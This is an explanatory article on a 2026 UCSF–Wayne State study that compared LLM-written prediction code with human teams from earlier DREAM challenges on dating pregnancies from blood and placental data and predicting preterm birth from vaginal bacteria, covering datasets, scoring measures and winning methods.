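# Design of the UCSF–Wayne State study comparing generative AI with human teams on preterm birth prediction

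## What the study compared

On 17 February 2026, researchers at UC San Francisco (UCSF) and Wayne State University in Detroit published a test of whether AI can take over the work of writing code that turns laboratory measurements into a prediction. The paper, *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal *Cell Reports Medicine*. The researchers asked eight large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can write prose and computer code on request, for programs to solve four prediction problems from pregnancy research. They then compared the programs' accuracy with the scores human teams had already reached in three open scientific competitions built on the same data, the DREAM challenges of 2019, 2022 and 2024.

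In two of the four problems, the program has to estimate gestational age, the number of weeks the pregnancy has advanced, from gene activity in the mother's blood or from DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) in the placenta. In the other two, it has to use the mix of bacteria in vaginal samples to predict which women will deliver preterm, before 37 weeks, or early preterm, before 32 weeks.

The researchers gave each of the eight LLMs each of the four tasks twice, asking once for code in R, a language that statisticians favour, and once for code in Python, a general-purpose language. For each of the 64 combinations of model, task and language, they used single-shot prompting, which means they asked once and ran the first answer without feedback or correction. Four of the LLMs produced code that completed at least one task. The best code roughly matched the median human team on three tasks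 and beat the top team on the fourth, the placental task.

Reuben Sarwal, a master's student at UCSF, and Victor Tarca, a high school student in Ann Arbor, Michigan, did much of the hands-on work. The paper credits the investigation to them and Claire Dubin of UCSF, who joined as an author after the July 2025 preprint. The three senior authors conceived the study: Marina Sirota, a professor of pediatrics at UCSF; Tomiko Oskotsky, who co-directs a repository of preterm birth data there; and Adi Tarca, a professor at Wayne State.

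These senior authors already knew the data. Sirota had co-led the DREAM challenge on vaginal bacteria, and Adi Tarca had led the other two. Another author, Gustavo Stolovitzky, pioneered the DREAM format, according to Wayne State University. So although the students could get working code in minutes, people who knew the datasets well had designed the test. This matters when the study is used as an example of what beginners can do with AI.

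### The press release's version

Many readers will have learned of the study from UCSF's own announcement, but most of the details in its description of the comparison need correcting. *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth* (Gadye, 2026) reports that several research teams and one further team, "paired with AI", all received "the same task", which was to forecast preterm birth using data on "more than 1,000" women. This suggests that two groups competed from the same starting point.

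The human entries came first, in some cases by years. Wayne State University dates the launch of the blood challenge to 2019. Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* that the challenge on vaginal bacteria ran from 5 July to 16 September 2022. Van Bömmel, Patel and Hoffmann (2025), who competed in the placental challenge, date it to 2024 in *Gestational Age prediction using CpG clusters in regularized regression*. Gadye writes that the AI project took six months from its start to the submission of a paper. If the paper was submitted at about the same time as the July 2025 preprint, the LLMs wrote their code in the first half of 2025. The release does get this order right further down, where Gadye describes the DREAM challenges as earlier work that Sirota's group hoped AI could do faster.

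Only two of the four problems involved predicting preterm birth. The 2019 competition was called the Preterm Birth Prediction challenge, and one half of it did require teams to predict preterm birth from blood, but Sarwal and colleagues used only the other half, on gestational age.

The "more than 1,000" women belong to only one of the three datasets. Golob and colleagues pooled nine earlier studies of vaginal bacteria, covering 1,268 women, and gave the data to the competing teams to build models on. The blood and placental samples came from other people. Predictions of preterm birth were scored on a much smaller group of women outside the 1,268.

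In the study, the researchers wrote the prompt, and the LLM's contribution ended with its first reply. "Paired with AI" is therefore also slightly misleading, because it suggests a scientist and a chatbot working through the problem together. Gadye's later phrase, "with no human input", is more accurate, though people still had to write the prompts and run the code.

The study compared the LLMs' results with scores that human teams had earned in an earlier competition. This has an advantage over comparisons in which researchers write their own human baseline, because the human scores come from people who were trying to win. The drawback is that nobody can go back and give the earlier teams the same instructions, inputs or number of attempts as the LLMs.

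### Why the predictions matter

About 11% of infants worldwide are born before 37 weeks, nearly 15 million a year by the figures Golob and colleagues cite, and preterm birth leads to nearly a million deaths annually. Surviving children have a higher risk of breathing problems, cerebral palsy, infections and blindness, especially if born before 32 weeks. If doctors know in time that a preterm birth is likely, they can give steroids to help the fetus mature and, before 32 weeks, magnesium sulfate to protect against cerebral palsy. Vaginal progesterone cuts births before 33 weeks by 45% among women with a short cervix in mid-pregnancy, according to Tarca, Pataki and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age*. A short cervix and an earlier spontaneous preterm birth are the two strongest predictors of spontaneous preterm birth,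 but they miss many cases. Sarwal and colleagues write that no reliable tool for assessing the risk is in clinical use.

Accurate dating matters partly because preterm birth is defined as birth before 37 weeks, so a baby can be misclassified if the date is wrong by two weeks. Dating also guides care during pregnancy. Sarwal and colleagues note that ultrasound estimates can be off by several weeks and that only 55.1% of women deliver within a week of their due date. Some of that spread is natural variation in the length of pregnancy, which no dating method would remove. A molecular blood test might one day date pregnancies more accurately than ultrasound.

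The placental task has a different use, since doctors normally get placental tissue only after delivery, when it is too late to help plan the birth. Researchers want a "placental clock" to spot placentas that look older than they are. Bhatti, Sufriyana and colleagues (2025), in *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing*, studied whether such accelerated ageing accompanies preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. An inaccurate clock can mislead researchers here, because its errors can be mistaken for signs of disease. Bhatti and colleagues concluded that earlier reports of accelerated ageing in preterm preeclampsia were probably artefacts of the models.

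### How a DREAM challenge works

The DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods) competitions began in 2006, according to the International Society for Computational Biology's *DREAM Challenges* page. Sage Bionetworks, the nonprofit that hosts them, now counts more than 60 challenges and over 30,000 participants on its *DREAMChallenges* page.

According to DREAM Challenges' *The Science of a DREAM Challenge* (2021), a challenge starts with a biomedical question and data that can answer it. The organisers release part of the data and withhold another part. Teams build models on the released data and submit their solutions to a leaderboard, which ranks the solutions by performance. Teams have time to learn from the scores before making a final submission. The organisers then evaluate the entries and publish the results and methods.

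Anyone may enter a DREAM challenge except the organisers and people who report to them. A challenge usually lasts three to six months, according to DREAM Challenges, although the one on vaginal bacteria was open for only about ten weeks. A committee tests different measures before choosing how to score each challenge. At least two of its members write the scoring code independently, so that one person's mistake does not decide the ranking.

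The organisers hid the answers in different ways. In the blood challenge, teams received the hidden group's gene measurements without the gestational ages, and sent back their estimates of those ages. In the vaginal bacteria challenge, teams packaged their models as software, and the organisers ran it on samples the teams never saw.

Either way, the arrangement depends on separating two sets of data. A team fits its model to the training set, which includes the outcomes. The test set is separate data used only to measure how well the fitted model predicts. A team that graded its model on the training set would nearly always overestimate its performance because of overfitting, which happens when a model treats accidents of the particular samples it was built on as patterns.

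Suppose a researcher has data on ten women, five who delivered preterm and five who did not, with 5,000 yes-or-no measurements on each woman that are as random as coin tosses. The chance that any one measurement matches the outcome perfectly, with "yes" for every preterm birth and "no" for every other birth or the reverse, is 2 in 1,024, or 1 in 512. Among 5,000 measurements, about ten should match perfectly by chance. A model built on any of those ten would be right about every woman in the training set but no better than a coin toss for a new patient.

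Biological data of this kind are easy to overfit. The placental dataset has some 360,000 measurements for each placenta but only a couple of thousand placentas. Golob and colleagues call testing on independent data a critical step to guard against overfitting, and they thought avoiding overfitting was probably essential to the best models in their challenge.

Researchers can test new methods against a finished challenge's data and scores, and the DREAM organisers describe the community's answers as a benchmark for future attempts. Sarwal and colleagues used the three pregnancy challenges this way, testing LLM-written code instead of a new team's entry.

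### The two measures

The dating tasks require estimates in weeks, and the study measures their accuracy with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. For example, if a model dates three pregnancies and misses by 1, −2 and 3 weeks, where the minus sign marks an estimate that was too low, the squared errors are 1, 4 and 9. Their average is about 4.67, so the RMSE is about 2.16 weeks. A lower RMSE is better.

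Squaring removes the signs, so overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel out, and it makes large misses count for more. In the example, the average error, ignoring signs, is exactly 2 weeks. A model that dated two pregnancies perfectly and missed the third by 6 weeks would have the same average error, but its RMSE would be about 3.46 weeks.

The RMSE that indicates no skill depends on how widely the gestational ages in a group are spread. A program that ignored the sample and always predicted the average age would get an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the true ages. An RMSE of 4 weeks is therefore respectable in a group that runs from early pregnancy to term, but poor in a group whose ages are close together. For the same reason, the blood and placental scores are not directly comparable.

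Preterm birth is a yes-or-no outcome, while a model typically produces a risk score. For this task the study uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen preterm case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Take five women. Two delivered preterm, and the model gave them scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Three delivered at term, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a preterm woman with a term woman. The score of 0.8 beats all three term scores. The score of 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.6. The model therefore ranks five pairs out of six correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

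The curve in the name comes from turning the scores into decisions. A doctor might raise the alarm for every score above some cut-off. A cut-off of 0.7 catches one of the two preterm births with no false alarms. A cut-off of 0.5 still catches only one, and raises a false alarm for one of the three term pregnancies. A cut-off of 0.35 catches both preterm births, still with one false alarm. The curve plots the share of preterm births caught against the share of term pregnancies wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it in this example is again 5/6.

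The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved all five numbers, its AUROC would stay the same, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that 40% of women given a 40% risk will deliver preterm. When there are few cases, each one can change the AUROC a lot. If the model had scored the second preterm woman at 0.25 instead of 0.4, she would have ranked below one more term woman, and the AUROC would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.67.

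The four tasks, with the labels that Sarwal and colleagues gave them, are these:

| Task | Input | Outcome to predict | Measure | Source challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood gene-expression task (Q1) | Gene activity in the mother's blood | Gestational age when the blood was drawn | RMSE, in weeks | Preterm Birth Prediction, 2019 |
| Placental methylation task (Q2) | DNA methylation in placental tissue | Gestational age | RMSE, in weeks | Placental Clock, 2024 |
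| Preterm birth task (Q3A) | Relative amounts of bacteria in vaginal samples | Birth before 37 weeks, yes or no | AUROC | Microbiome Preterm Birth, 2022 |
| Early preterm birth task (Q3B) | Relative amounts of bacteria in vaginal samples | Birth before 32 weeks, yes or no | AUROC | Microbiome Preterm Birth, 2022 |

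## Dating a pregnancy from blood and placental tissue: data and human results

The two dating tasks come from different challenges and use different tissues, but they pose the same statistical problem. Teams must estimate gestational age in weeks from thousands of measurements per sample, with far fewer samples than measurements.

### The blood samples

The blood came from a long-running study of pregnant women in Detroit, who gave samples at prenatal visits about four weeks apart until they delivered. Tarca and colleagues measured gene activity in 703 samples from 133 of these women, deliberately including many complicated pregnancies. Forty-nine of the women had a normal pregnancy and delivered at term, 34 went into labour early, 37 delivered early after their waters broke before labour, and 13 had early preeclampsia that led doctors to deliver the baby before 34 weeks. The researchers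 added 32 already public samples from 16 more normal pregnancies, for a total of 735 samples from 149 women.

Gene activity here means the amount of RNA that blood cells have made from each gene. A laboratory at the University of Michigan measured it with microarrays, which are chips covered in short strands of DNA. RNA from each gene sticks to matching strands, and more RNA makes that spot on the chip glow brighter. Software then combines the readings into one number per gene. The data are in the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public archive, and the LLMs' code later had to download them from there.

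The "true" gestational age of each sample was based on the woman's last menstrual period, or on her first ultrasound if the two dates differed by more than a week. Seventy per cent of the women had that scan before 14 weeks, when ultrasound dating is most accurate, so errors in these ages should be small compared with those of the blood models.

Tarca and colleagues randomly split the samples into a training set of 367 and a test set of 368, keeping all of each woman's samples in the same set. Otherwise, a model could have learned features specific to one woman's blood at 20 weeks and used them to date her sample from 24 weeks, which would not help with a new patient. They also put all 32 public samples in the training set so that no team could look up the gestational age of a test sample.

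The Detroit women gave about five samples each, so the 368 test samples probably came from only about 70 women. Predictions for samples from the same woman tend to be wrong in similar ways, so the test set carries less information than 368 samples from separate women would.

### How the blood teams did

The organisers did not tell the teams the gestational ages of the test samples, which samples came from the same woman, or which pregnancies had complications. Between 22 May and 15 August 2019, each team could submit up to five sets of estimates for the test samples. A leaderboard showed the RMSE of each set immediately, and only a team's best score counted, which slightly inflates the human results.

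87 teams submitted 331 sets of estimates, but only 37 supplied the code and methods description required for the final ranking. Bálint Ármin Pataki and István Csabai of Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest won with an RMSE of 4.5 weeks. Sarwal and colleagues give the median team's RMSE as 5.4 weeks.

The baseline for these scores is the standard deviation of the true ages, which is the RMSE of always guessing the average. We can estimate it from the winners' results, which had an RMSE of 4.5 weeks and a correlation (r) of 0.83 with the true ages. The RMSE of any set of estimates is at least the standard deviation of the true ages multiplied by √(1 − r²), and it is close to that minimum when the estimates are well calibrated. Since √(1 − 0.83²) is about 0.56, the standard deviation was at most about 4.5 / 0.56, or 8 weeks, and probably close to that. This is plausible for blood drawn at any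 time from about the eighth week to delivery.

A blind guess misses by about 8 weeks. The winners' error was roughly 44% smaller and the median team's was about a third smaller, so blood clearly contains information about the stage of pregnancy. However, with a typical error of 4.5 weeks, the best model could easily date a 34-week pregnancy as full term.

On average, the winners' model overestimated gestational age by 3.7 weeks for first-trimester samples and by only 0.6 weeks for second-trimester samples, and underestimated it by nearly 2 weeks for third-trimester samples. Tarca and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger number of second-trimester samples in the training set. Any model that limits its errors by estimating close to the average when a sample's evidence is weak would also show some of this pattern. The errors were about the same in normal and complicated pregnancies.

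To check whether the winners' lead was luck, Tarca and colleagues simulated the contest 1,000 times, each time drawing a new test set at random from the real one, with some samples repeated and others left out. Pataki and Csabai beat the runner-up more than three times as often as they lost to it, which met the organisers' threshold for a meaningful difference.

After the challenge, the organisers built a smaller model that used 249 genes. To help choose the genes, they used information about which samples came from the same woman, which the teams never had. The model's RMSE was 5.1 weeks, better than the median team's but worse than the winners'.

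### Penalised regression

Teams near the top of the blood challenge used neural networks, random forests and several kinds of linear model. Pataki and Csabai won with a linear model. They removed samples that looked like outliers and put the genes on a common scale within each laboratory batch. They then ranked the genes by how strongly each followed the main patterns of variation across the samples, kept about 6,000, and fitted a ridge regression, a form of penalised regression, to those genes.

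A linear model estimates age by multiplying each measurement by a coefficient and adding up the results:

estimated age = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the measurements on one sample, β₁ to βₚ are their coefficients, and β₀ is a constant. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors on the training set. This works well with ten measurements and a thousand samples. When there are more measurements than samples, infinitely many sets of coefficients usually fit the training set perfectly, and most of them are useless for predicting new samples.

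Suppose two measurements always have the same value in the training set, and the true age is 20 weeks plus 10 times that value. Coefficients of 5 and 5 fit perfectly, but so do 1,010 and −1,000, because both pairs add up to 10. If noise raises the first measurement in a new sample by 0.01, the estimate shifts by 0.05 weeks with the first pair of coefficients and by 10.1 weeks with the second.

Penalised regression avoids this by charging a price for large coefficients. Van Bömmel and colleagues, who competed in the placental challenge, used a version known as the elastic net. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the following quantity:

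½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ² ]

The part before the plus sign measures how badly the model fits, where yᵢ is the true age of sample i and xᵢⱼ is measurement j on that sample. The part after the plus sign is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary regression. If λ is very large, the coefficients shrink almost to zero and the model predicts nearly the same age for every sample.

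The other setting, α, controls the kind of penalty. At α = 0 the penalty depends on the squares of the coefficients, and the method is ridge regression. Squaring penalizes one large coefficient more than several small ones with the same total, so ridge spreads the weight over measurements that carry the same information. In the example, the two coefficients would be equal, each slightly below 5. At α = 1 the penalty depends on the coefficients' absolute sizes, and the method is the lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those measurements from the model. An elastic net uses an α between 0 and 1, so it can drop unhelpful measurements while spreading the weight among related useful ones.

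Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which doesn't require the test set. They divide the training set into, say, five parts. For each candidate λ, they fit the model on four parts and measure its error on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They then choose the λ with the lowest average error.

The placental data have about 360,000 measurements per sample but only 1,742 training samples. Penalised regression suits such data partly because the methylation of many sites changes together as a pregnancy advances, so a model that averages over many sites can cancel out much of the noise in each. Ridge regression, a form of penalised regression, is also quick to compute. Its solution can be found from a table comparing every pair of samples, which has about 3 million entries, instead of a table comparing every pair of measurements, which would have about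 130 billion.

Shrinking the coefficients has the drawback of also pulling the estimates towards the average. In addition, a linear model can only add up separate effects. If a site mattered only in placentas from one kind of pregnancy, the model would miss this unless someone built that dependence into it, as the winners of the placental challenge tried to do.

### Methylation arrays and placental clocks

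DNA methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to DNA. In human tissue, the tags sit mostly at CpG sites, where the DNA letter C is followed by a G. They can affect which genes are active without changing the genetic sequence. At any one site, each copy of the DNA either has the tag or lacks it. A tissue sample contains DNA from many cells, so laboratories measure the share of copies with the tag, from 0 to 1.

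A methylation array is a chip that measures this share at a fixed list of sites. Illumina has sold successive versions covering about 27,000, 450,000 and 850,000 sites. Some sites gain or lose methylation steadily during pregnancy, so models called placental clocks can use them to estimate a placenta's age.

Benjamin Mayne and colleagues built the first such clock in 2017, using sites on the 27,000-site array. According to *Epigenetic clocks and female fertility timeline*, they used 387 samples from 12 datasets, all from healthy pregnancies, and their clock needed only 62 CpG sites. *Using epigenetic clocks in environmental epigenetics* gives a figure of 170 samples, probably the portion they used for training.

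In *Placental epigenetic clocks*, Lee, Choufani and colleagues (2019) used the 450,000-site array and a training set of 1,102 placental samples from 5 to 42 weeks of gestation. They designed their main clock, which uses 558 sites chosen by elastic net, to work in complicated pregnancies too. They also found that clocks built for other tissues, including umbilical cord blood, do not date placentas accurately.

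The organisers of the placental challenge presented these two clocks as the ones to beat. According to DREAM Challenges, Mayne's clock had an average error of 2.6 weeks and Lee's had one of 0.96 weeks on the same independent data. Lee's figure is not directly comparable with the 2024 winner's RMSE of 1.24 weeks, because the two clocks were tested on different placentas and scored with different measures. DREAM Challenges describes the 0.96 as a mean error, whereas a later review, *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age*, describes the error of Lee's clock as a median. The RMSE is especially sensitive to the largest errors, while a median does not reflect their size.

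### The placental challenge

For the 2024 challenge, Bhatti and colleagues collected 1,842 placental methylation profiles that other researchers had made public. Of these, 930 came from the 450,000-site array and 912 from the 850,000-site array. Teams could train on 1,742 of the profiles, and the organisers used the other 100 for the leaderboard. For the final test, the organisers measured methylation in 384 new placentas from normal and complicated pregnancies and kept those data private.

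Combining public data from many laboratories introduces batch effects, which are differences caused by how each laboratory handled its samples. If one study collected only early placentas and its equipment gave slightly high readings, a model could learn that high readings mean an early placenta, and would then fail on samples from other laboratories.

A model that had learned the batch effects of particular studies could rank high on the leaderboard and still do badly in the final test. When Patel, who was on van Bömmel's team, asked on the challenge's forum for background information about the hidden samples, the organiser Gaurav Bhatti declined to release it but explained where the samples came from. The leaderboard placentas were from the same studies as the training data and so had the same batch effects. The 384 test placentas were all from one centre in Detroit and a fairly uniform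 population.

The placental test was stricter in this respect than the blood test, whose training and test samples came from the same Detroit study. Teams in the placental challenge also got no feedback on the final test set.

On the placental task, the winning team's RMSE was 1.24 weeks, about half the median team's 2.5. In the blood challenge, the winners' error was only about 17% below the median. Matching the median team is therefore a weaker result on the placental task, because much more accurate predictions were possible from the same data.

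The archive record for the test data, *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies* (2025), gives the top model's mean absolute error as 0.99 weeks. The model's RMSE is about 1.25 times as large, which is the ratio expected when errors follow a bell curve. So the model doesn't seem to have made a few very large errors among many near-perfect estimates.

Van Bömmel's team, whose entry was more ordinary, selected CpG sites whose methylation tracked gestational age, grouped sites with similar methylation patterns, and used the median value of each group as an input to an elastic net. One version used 434 sites in 176 groups. On the 1,742 training placentas, its predictions had an RMSE of 2.65 weeks and a correlation of 0.96 with the true ages. The team also tried a Gaussian process, a more flexible method that can fit curves, but the elastic net did better in cross-validation.

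Applying the same calculation as for the blood data to their figures gives a standard deviation of around nine weeks for the ages of the training placentas. If the 384 test placentas had a similar spread, always guessing the average age would have given an RMSE of about nine weeks, and the median team's RMSE was nearly three-quarters lower. The test placentas may have been closer together in age, in which case the teams' scores are less impressive. Even so, placental methylation seems to be a far more precise guide to the stage of pregnancy than gene activity in the mother's blood.

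### The winning placental model

The winning team described its clock in a preprint, *rplec* (2025), named after the software package that lets other researchers use it. The team wanted to fix a weakness of earlier clocks, which were less accurate in the earlier trimesters. Its model works in three stages:

1. An elastic net estimates gestational age from methylation. The team trained it only on placentas from normal pregnancies.
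2. Another model corrects the estimate for complications that tend to end a pregnancy early. The team trained it on placentas from such pregnancies, and what it predicts is the residual, meaning the error left over from the first stage.
3. A final correction depends on the estimated age itself. If the model tends to be wrong in a particular direction for young placentas, for instance, this stage can adjust for it.

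In a hypothetical case, the first stage dates a placenta at 37 weeks. The correction for complications subtracts 1.5 weeks and the correction for age adds 0.3, for a final estimate of 35.8 weeks.

The second stage depends on which placentas came from complicated pregnancies, but the organisers released no clinical information about the test placentas. The software package includes a table of average values used to put the inputs on a common scale, *plec_scaler_mean dataset* (2025), whose column names refer to predictions of preeclampsia, restricted growth, preterm birth and several other conditions. The model apparently predicts these conditions from the methylation data and uses the predictions in place of a medical record. If so, the team needed clinical information to train the model but not to apply it. The finished clock takes only methylation values as input, from 10,433 CpG sites.

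The team also compared its clock with the earlier ones on preterm placentas. The new clock's RMSE was 0.56 weeks, against 1.70 for Lee's clock and 4.02 for Mayne's. This comparison probably overstates the new clock's accuracy. Its error was less than half its error on the hidden test set, as one would expect if the comparison included placentas it had been trained on.

Sarwal and colleagues describe the winning model differently, as "multi-stage random forest models", each using thousands of methylation sites, together with public clinical information about the training placentas. Unlike an elastic net, a random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts samples through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether methylation at a certain site is above 0.4.

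The two accounts agree on the multiple stages, the thousands of sites, the clinical information and the test score (1.24 weeks in one, 1.245 in the other), so they clearly describe the same entry. The team's own account of the model type is more likely to be right, because the team built the model and stated in the preprint that it used elastic regression for the three stages. The table of average values also fits this account, since putting inputs on a common scale is standard practice for penalised regression but makes almost no difference to a random forest. The team may still have used random forests somewhere in the original entry and left them out of the preprint's short description, since several of the paper's authors helped run the challenge and could have seen the submitted code.

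The difference affects how to interpret the result of the one task on which an LLM beat the top human team. The best LLM-written program used ridge regression. If the winning team had used random forests, the result would look like a simple linear method beating a complicated non-linear one. If it used elastic nets, as seems likely, both sides used penalised regression and differed mainly in the two stages of corrections that the human team added.

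## Predicting preterm birth from vaginal bacteria: data and human results

The placenta and the mother's blood both change as a pregnancy advances, so teams in the dating challenges could expect to find a signal. Teams had less reason to expect one in the preterm birth tasks. DREAM Challenges, on its page for the 2022 microbiome challenge, described a controversy over whether the vaginal bacteria of women who deliver preterm differ at all from those of women who deliver at term.

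Several studies had found that women who delivered preterm were more likely to have diverse vaginal bacteria, or bacteria not dominated by *Lactobacillus*, a common vaginal genus. Using this pattern to predict preterm birth had proved difficult. Most attempts used one small dataset. Golob and colleagues cite an exception that used 12 datasets, where the AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.79. An AUROC of 0.28 means that a model usually gives term pregnancies higher risk scores than preterm ones.

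### The women and their samples

The organisers combined nine earlier studies for training and used two unpublished collections for the test, one from Wayne State University and one from Stanford University.

| Dataset | Women | Samples | Term births | Preterm births | Early preterm births (also counted as preterm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, nine studies | 1,268 | 3,578 | 851 | 417 | 170 |
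| Test, Wayne State | 60 | 159 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Test, Stanford | 88 | 172 | 48 | 40 | 8 |

A third of the women in the training set and 41% of those in the test set delivered preterm, compared with about 11% worldwide, because researchers in this field deliberately include extra preterm cases. This doesn't distort the AUROC, which only compares cases with non-cases, but a much larger share of a model's positive predictions would be false among ordinary patients. The test set included only 13 early preterm births, so every score for predicting them is imprecise.

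The training records often did not show why a baby came early. Some preterm births begin with spontaneous labour or the waters breaking, while others happen because doctors deliver the baby early after a complication such as preeclampsia. Bacteria are a more plausible cause of the spontaneous kind, so mixing the two probably made any link with bacteria harder to detect. All 20 preterm births in the Wayne State test set were spontaneous. The 40 women in the comparison group had no complications and delivered between 38 and 42 weeks. The two groups therefore differed more clearly than a doctor's patients would, since those include women with complications and women who deliver at 37 weeks.

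### One gene, read in different places

Laboratories usually identify the bacteria in a swab by reading part of one gene, the 16S ribosomal RNA gene. All bacteria have this gene because they need it to make proteins. Some stretches of it are nearly the same in every species, while others vary. A laboratory uses the constant stretches to locate a variable stretch between them, copies that stretch many times, and sequences the copies. Software then corrects reading errors and counts how often each distinct sequence appears. If 800 of the 1,000 sequences from a swab belong to *Lactobacillus crispatus*, that species has a relative abundance of 0.8.

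The nine studies had copied different stretches of the gene and used different machines. If two laboratories tested the same swab, one reading near the start of the gene and the other near the middle, they would get different sequences for the same species. A program that simply pooled the results would record two unrelated bacteria, each present in only one study. When Golob and colleagues mapped the raw sequences so that similar samples lay close together, the samples clustered by laboratory technique. As in the placental challenge, a model could have learned these batch effects instead of the biology.

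Converting every sequence to a species name does not fully solve this. The names overlapped poorly between studies, particularly for the less common bacteria, and Golob and colleagues warn that software often assigns a wrong species with too much confidence.

### Placing the sequences on one tree

The organisers instead used MaLiAmPi, an open-source tool created by Jonathan Golob of the University of Michigan, according to UCSF's *Predicting Early Deliveries*. For each short sequence, it searches a public database for about ten full-length 16S genes that match equally well. It builds a single evolutionary tree from all of these genes, with closely related bacteria on neighbouring branches, then places each short sequence where it fits best on the tree. Because the tree covers the whole gene, sequences from the start and the middle of the gene should land in nearly the same place if they come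 from the same bacterium.

The tool next groups sequences that lie close together on the tree into "phylotypes", which are used in place of species. The organisers supplied versions with cut-off distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, where a larger distance gives fewer, broader groups. One team's input tables had roughly 9,700, 3,700 and 1,900 columns at these distances, nearly all of them phylotypes. At a distance of 0.1, a single species often splits into several phylotypes, and the early preterm models that used this setting all relied on four phylotypes resembling *Lactobacillus crispatus*.

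After this step, samples from different studies overlapped on the map. The method also worked for the test samples, which the organisers obtained only after releasing the training data. More than 99% of the test sequences fell into phylotypes already in the training set, so a model built on the old studies could be applied to the new ones.

Teams also received measures of each sample's diversity. A common measure is the Shannon index, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the relative abundance of bacterium i. A sample with only one kind of bacterium scores 0, and one with ten kinds in equal amounts scores about 2.30. Harmonisation worked less well for the diversity measures, and Shannon values from one study that had used an older sequencing method remained about ten times higher than expected. The remaining inputs were tables of species, genera and families, the raw sequence counts, and a "community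 state type" that classifies each sample by its overall mix of bacteria. Teams could also use the week of sampling and the woman's age and race where the studies had recorded them.

### The rules

Each team could submit up to five models during the ten weeks the challenge was open. The organisers showed the results on a live leaderboard and kept each team's best model for the final ranking.

As in the blood challenge, counting only a team's best score inflates the human results somewhat. If a team's five models were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score would be about 0.035 too high on average. The real effect was probably smaller, because models from the same team tend to make similar mistakes.

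For the early preterm test, the organisers used only samples taken by 28 weeks. A sample from week 33 would prove that the woman had not delivered before 32 weeks, and a model could then predict the outcome from the sampling date instead of the bacteria. The organisers did not promise a fixed sampling schedule, so models had to work with either one sample or several from each woman.

The organisers chose the AUROC as the main measure at the outset. The final score was the mean AUROC over 1,000 random redraws of the test set, the method that the organisers of the blood challenge had used to check their ranking. Here the organisers drew whole pregnancies instead of single samples. They also gave teams a working example, a random forest already packaged in the required format.

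### Tree-based models

Nearly all of the best entries used decision trees, the building blocks of a random forest. To build a tree, a program tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Shannon index is above 1.2, and picks the one that best separates the preterm from the term samples. It then splits each resulting group in the same way, and so on. The answers for a new sample place it in one of the final groups, and its risk score is the share of preterm births among the training samples in that group.

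A decision tree that keeps growing will eventually classify every training sample correctly, partly by fitting chance patterns. A random forest reduces this overfitting by averaging many trees. Each tree is trained on its own random draw of the training samples, and each split is chosen from a random selection of the measurements. This makes the trees differ, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Boosting also combines many trees but builds them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

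Trees suit bacterial data because most of the thousands of phylotypes are absent from most women, and a tree can ignore measurements that don't help separate the groups. Trees can also represent effects that depend on timing. A review, *The Pathophysiology of Spontaneous Preterm Birth* (2026), gives an example that appears to come from this challenge. *Lactobacillus* species were generally associated with a lower risk of preterm birth, but a type resembling *Lactobacillus jensenii* was associated with a higher risk when it was present in the second trimester. A tree can split the data by trimester and then by the bacterium, whereas a plain linear model gives the bacterium the same weight throughout pregnancy unless someone adds a term combining the two.

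### The winning models

A team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison won the preterm birth task with an AUROC of 0.69. The team used LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, with 1,991 variables per sample. These included phylotypes, species and broader groups of bacteria, diversity measures, the community type, and the woman's age, race and week of sampling. The team dropped bacteria that were rare in the training studies and left out samples taken after 32 weeks. It chose the model's settings by cross-validation, keeping each woman's samples in the same fold.

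One of the nine studies had far more sequences per sample than the rest, averaging about 185,000 against fewer than 50,000. The team therefore trained one model on all the studies and another on that study alone, and blended their predictions according to how many sequences a new sample had and when it was taken. This may have helped in the test, because most of the Stanford samples had over 100,000 sequences.

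The team then combined each woman's samples into one prediction, giving later samples more weight. Each sample's weight was the week of pregnancy when it was taken, divided by the sum of the weeks for all her samples. Suppose a woman gave samples at 10, 20 and 30 weeks, and the model predicted risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so her overall risk is about 0.47, compared with 0.40 for a plain average.

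The winning entry for early preterm birth was much simpler. The Techtmann Lab at Michigan Technological University trained a single random forest with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and scored 0.87. Its inputs were the finest phylotypes, the community type, the diversity measures, race and the week of sampling. The team did not select measurements or tune the model, and suggested that this had kept the model from overfitting. The model itself takes only a few lines of code, so the entry's lead did not come from elaborate programming.

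These are the two best teams on each task, with their scores before and after the organisers took away the week of sampling:

| Task | Team | Method | AUROC | AUROC without week of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm | Wisconsin | Boosted trees | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Preterm | AI4KnowledgeLAB | Average of three random forests | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Early preterm | Techtmann Lab | One random forest | 0.87 | 0.84 |
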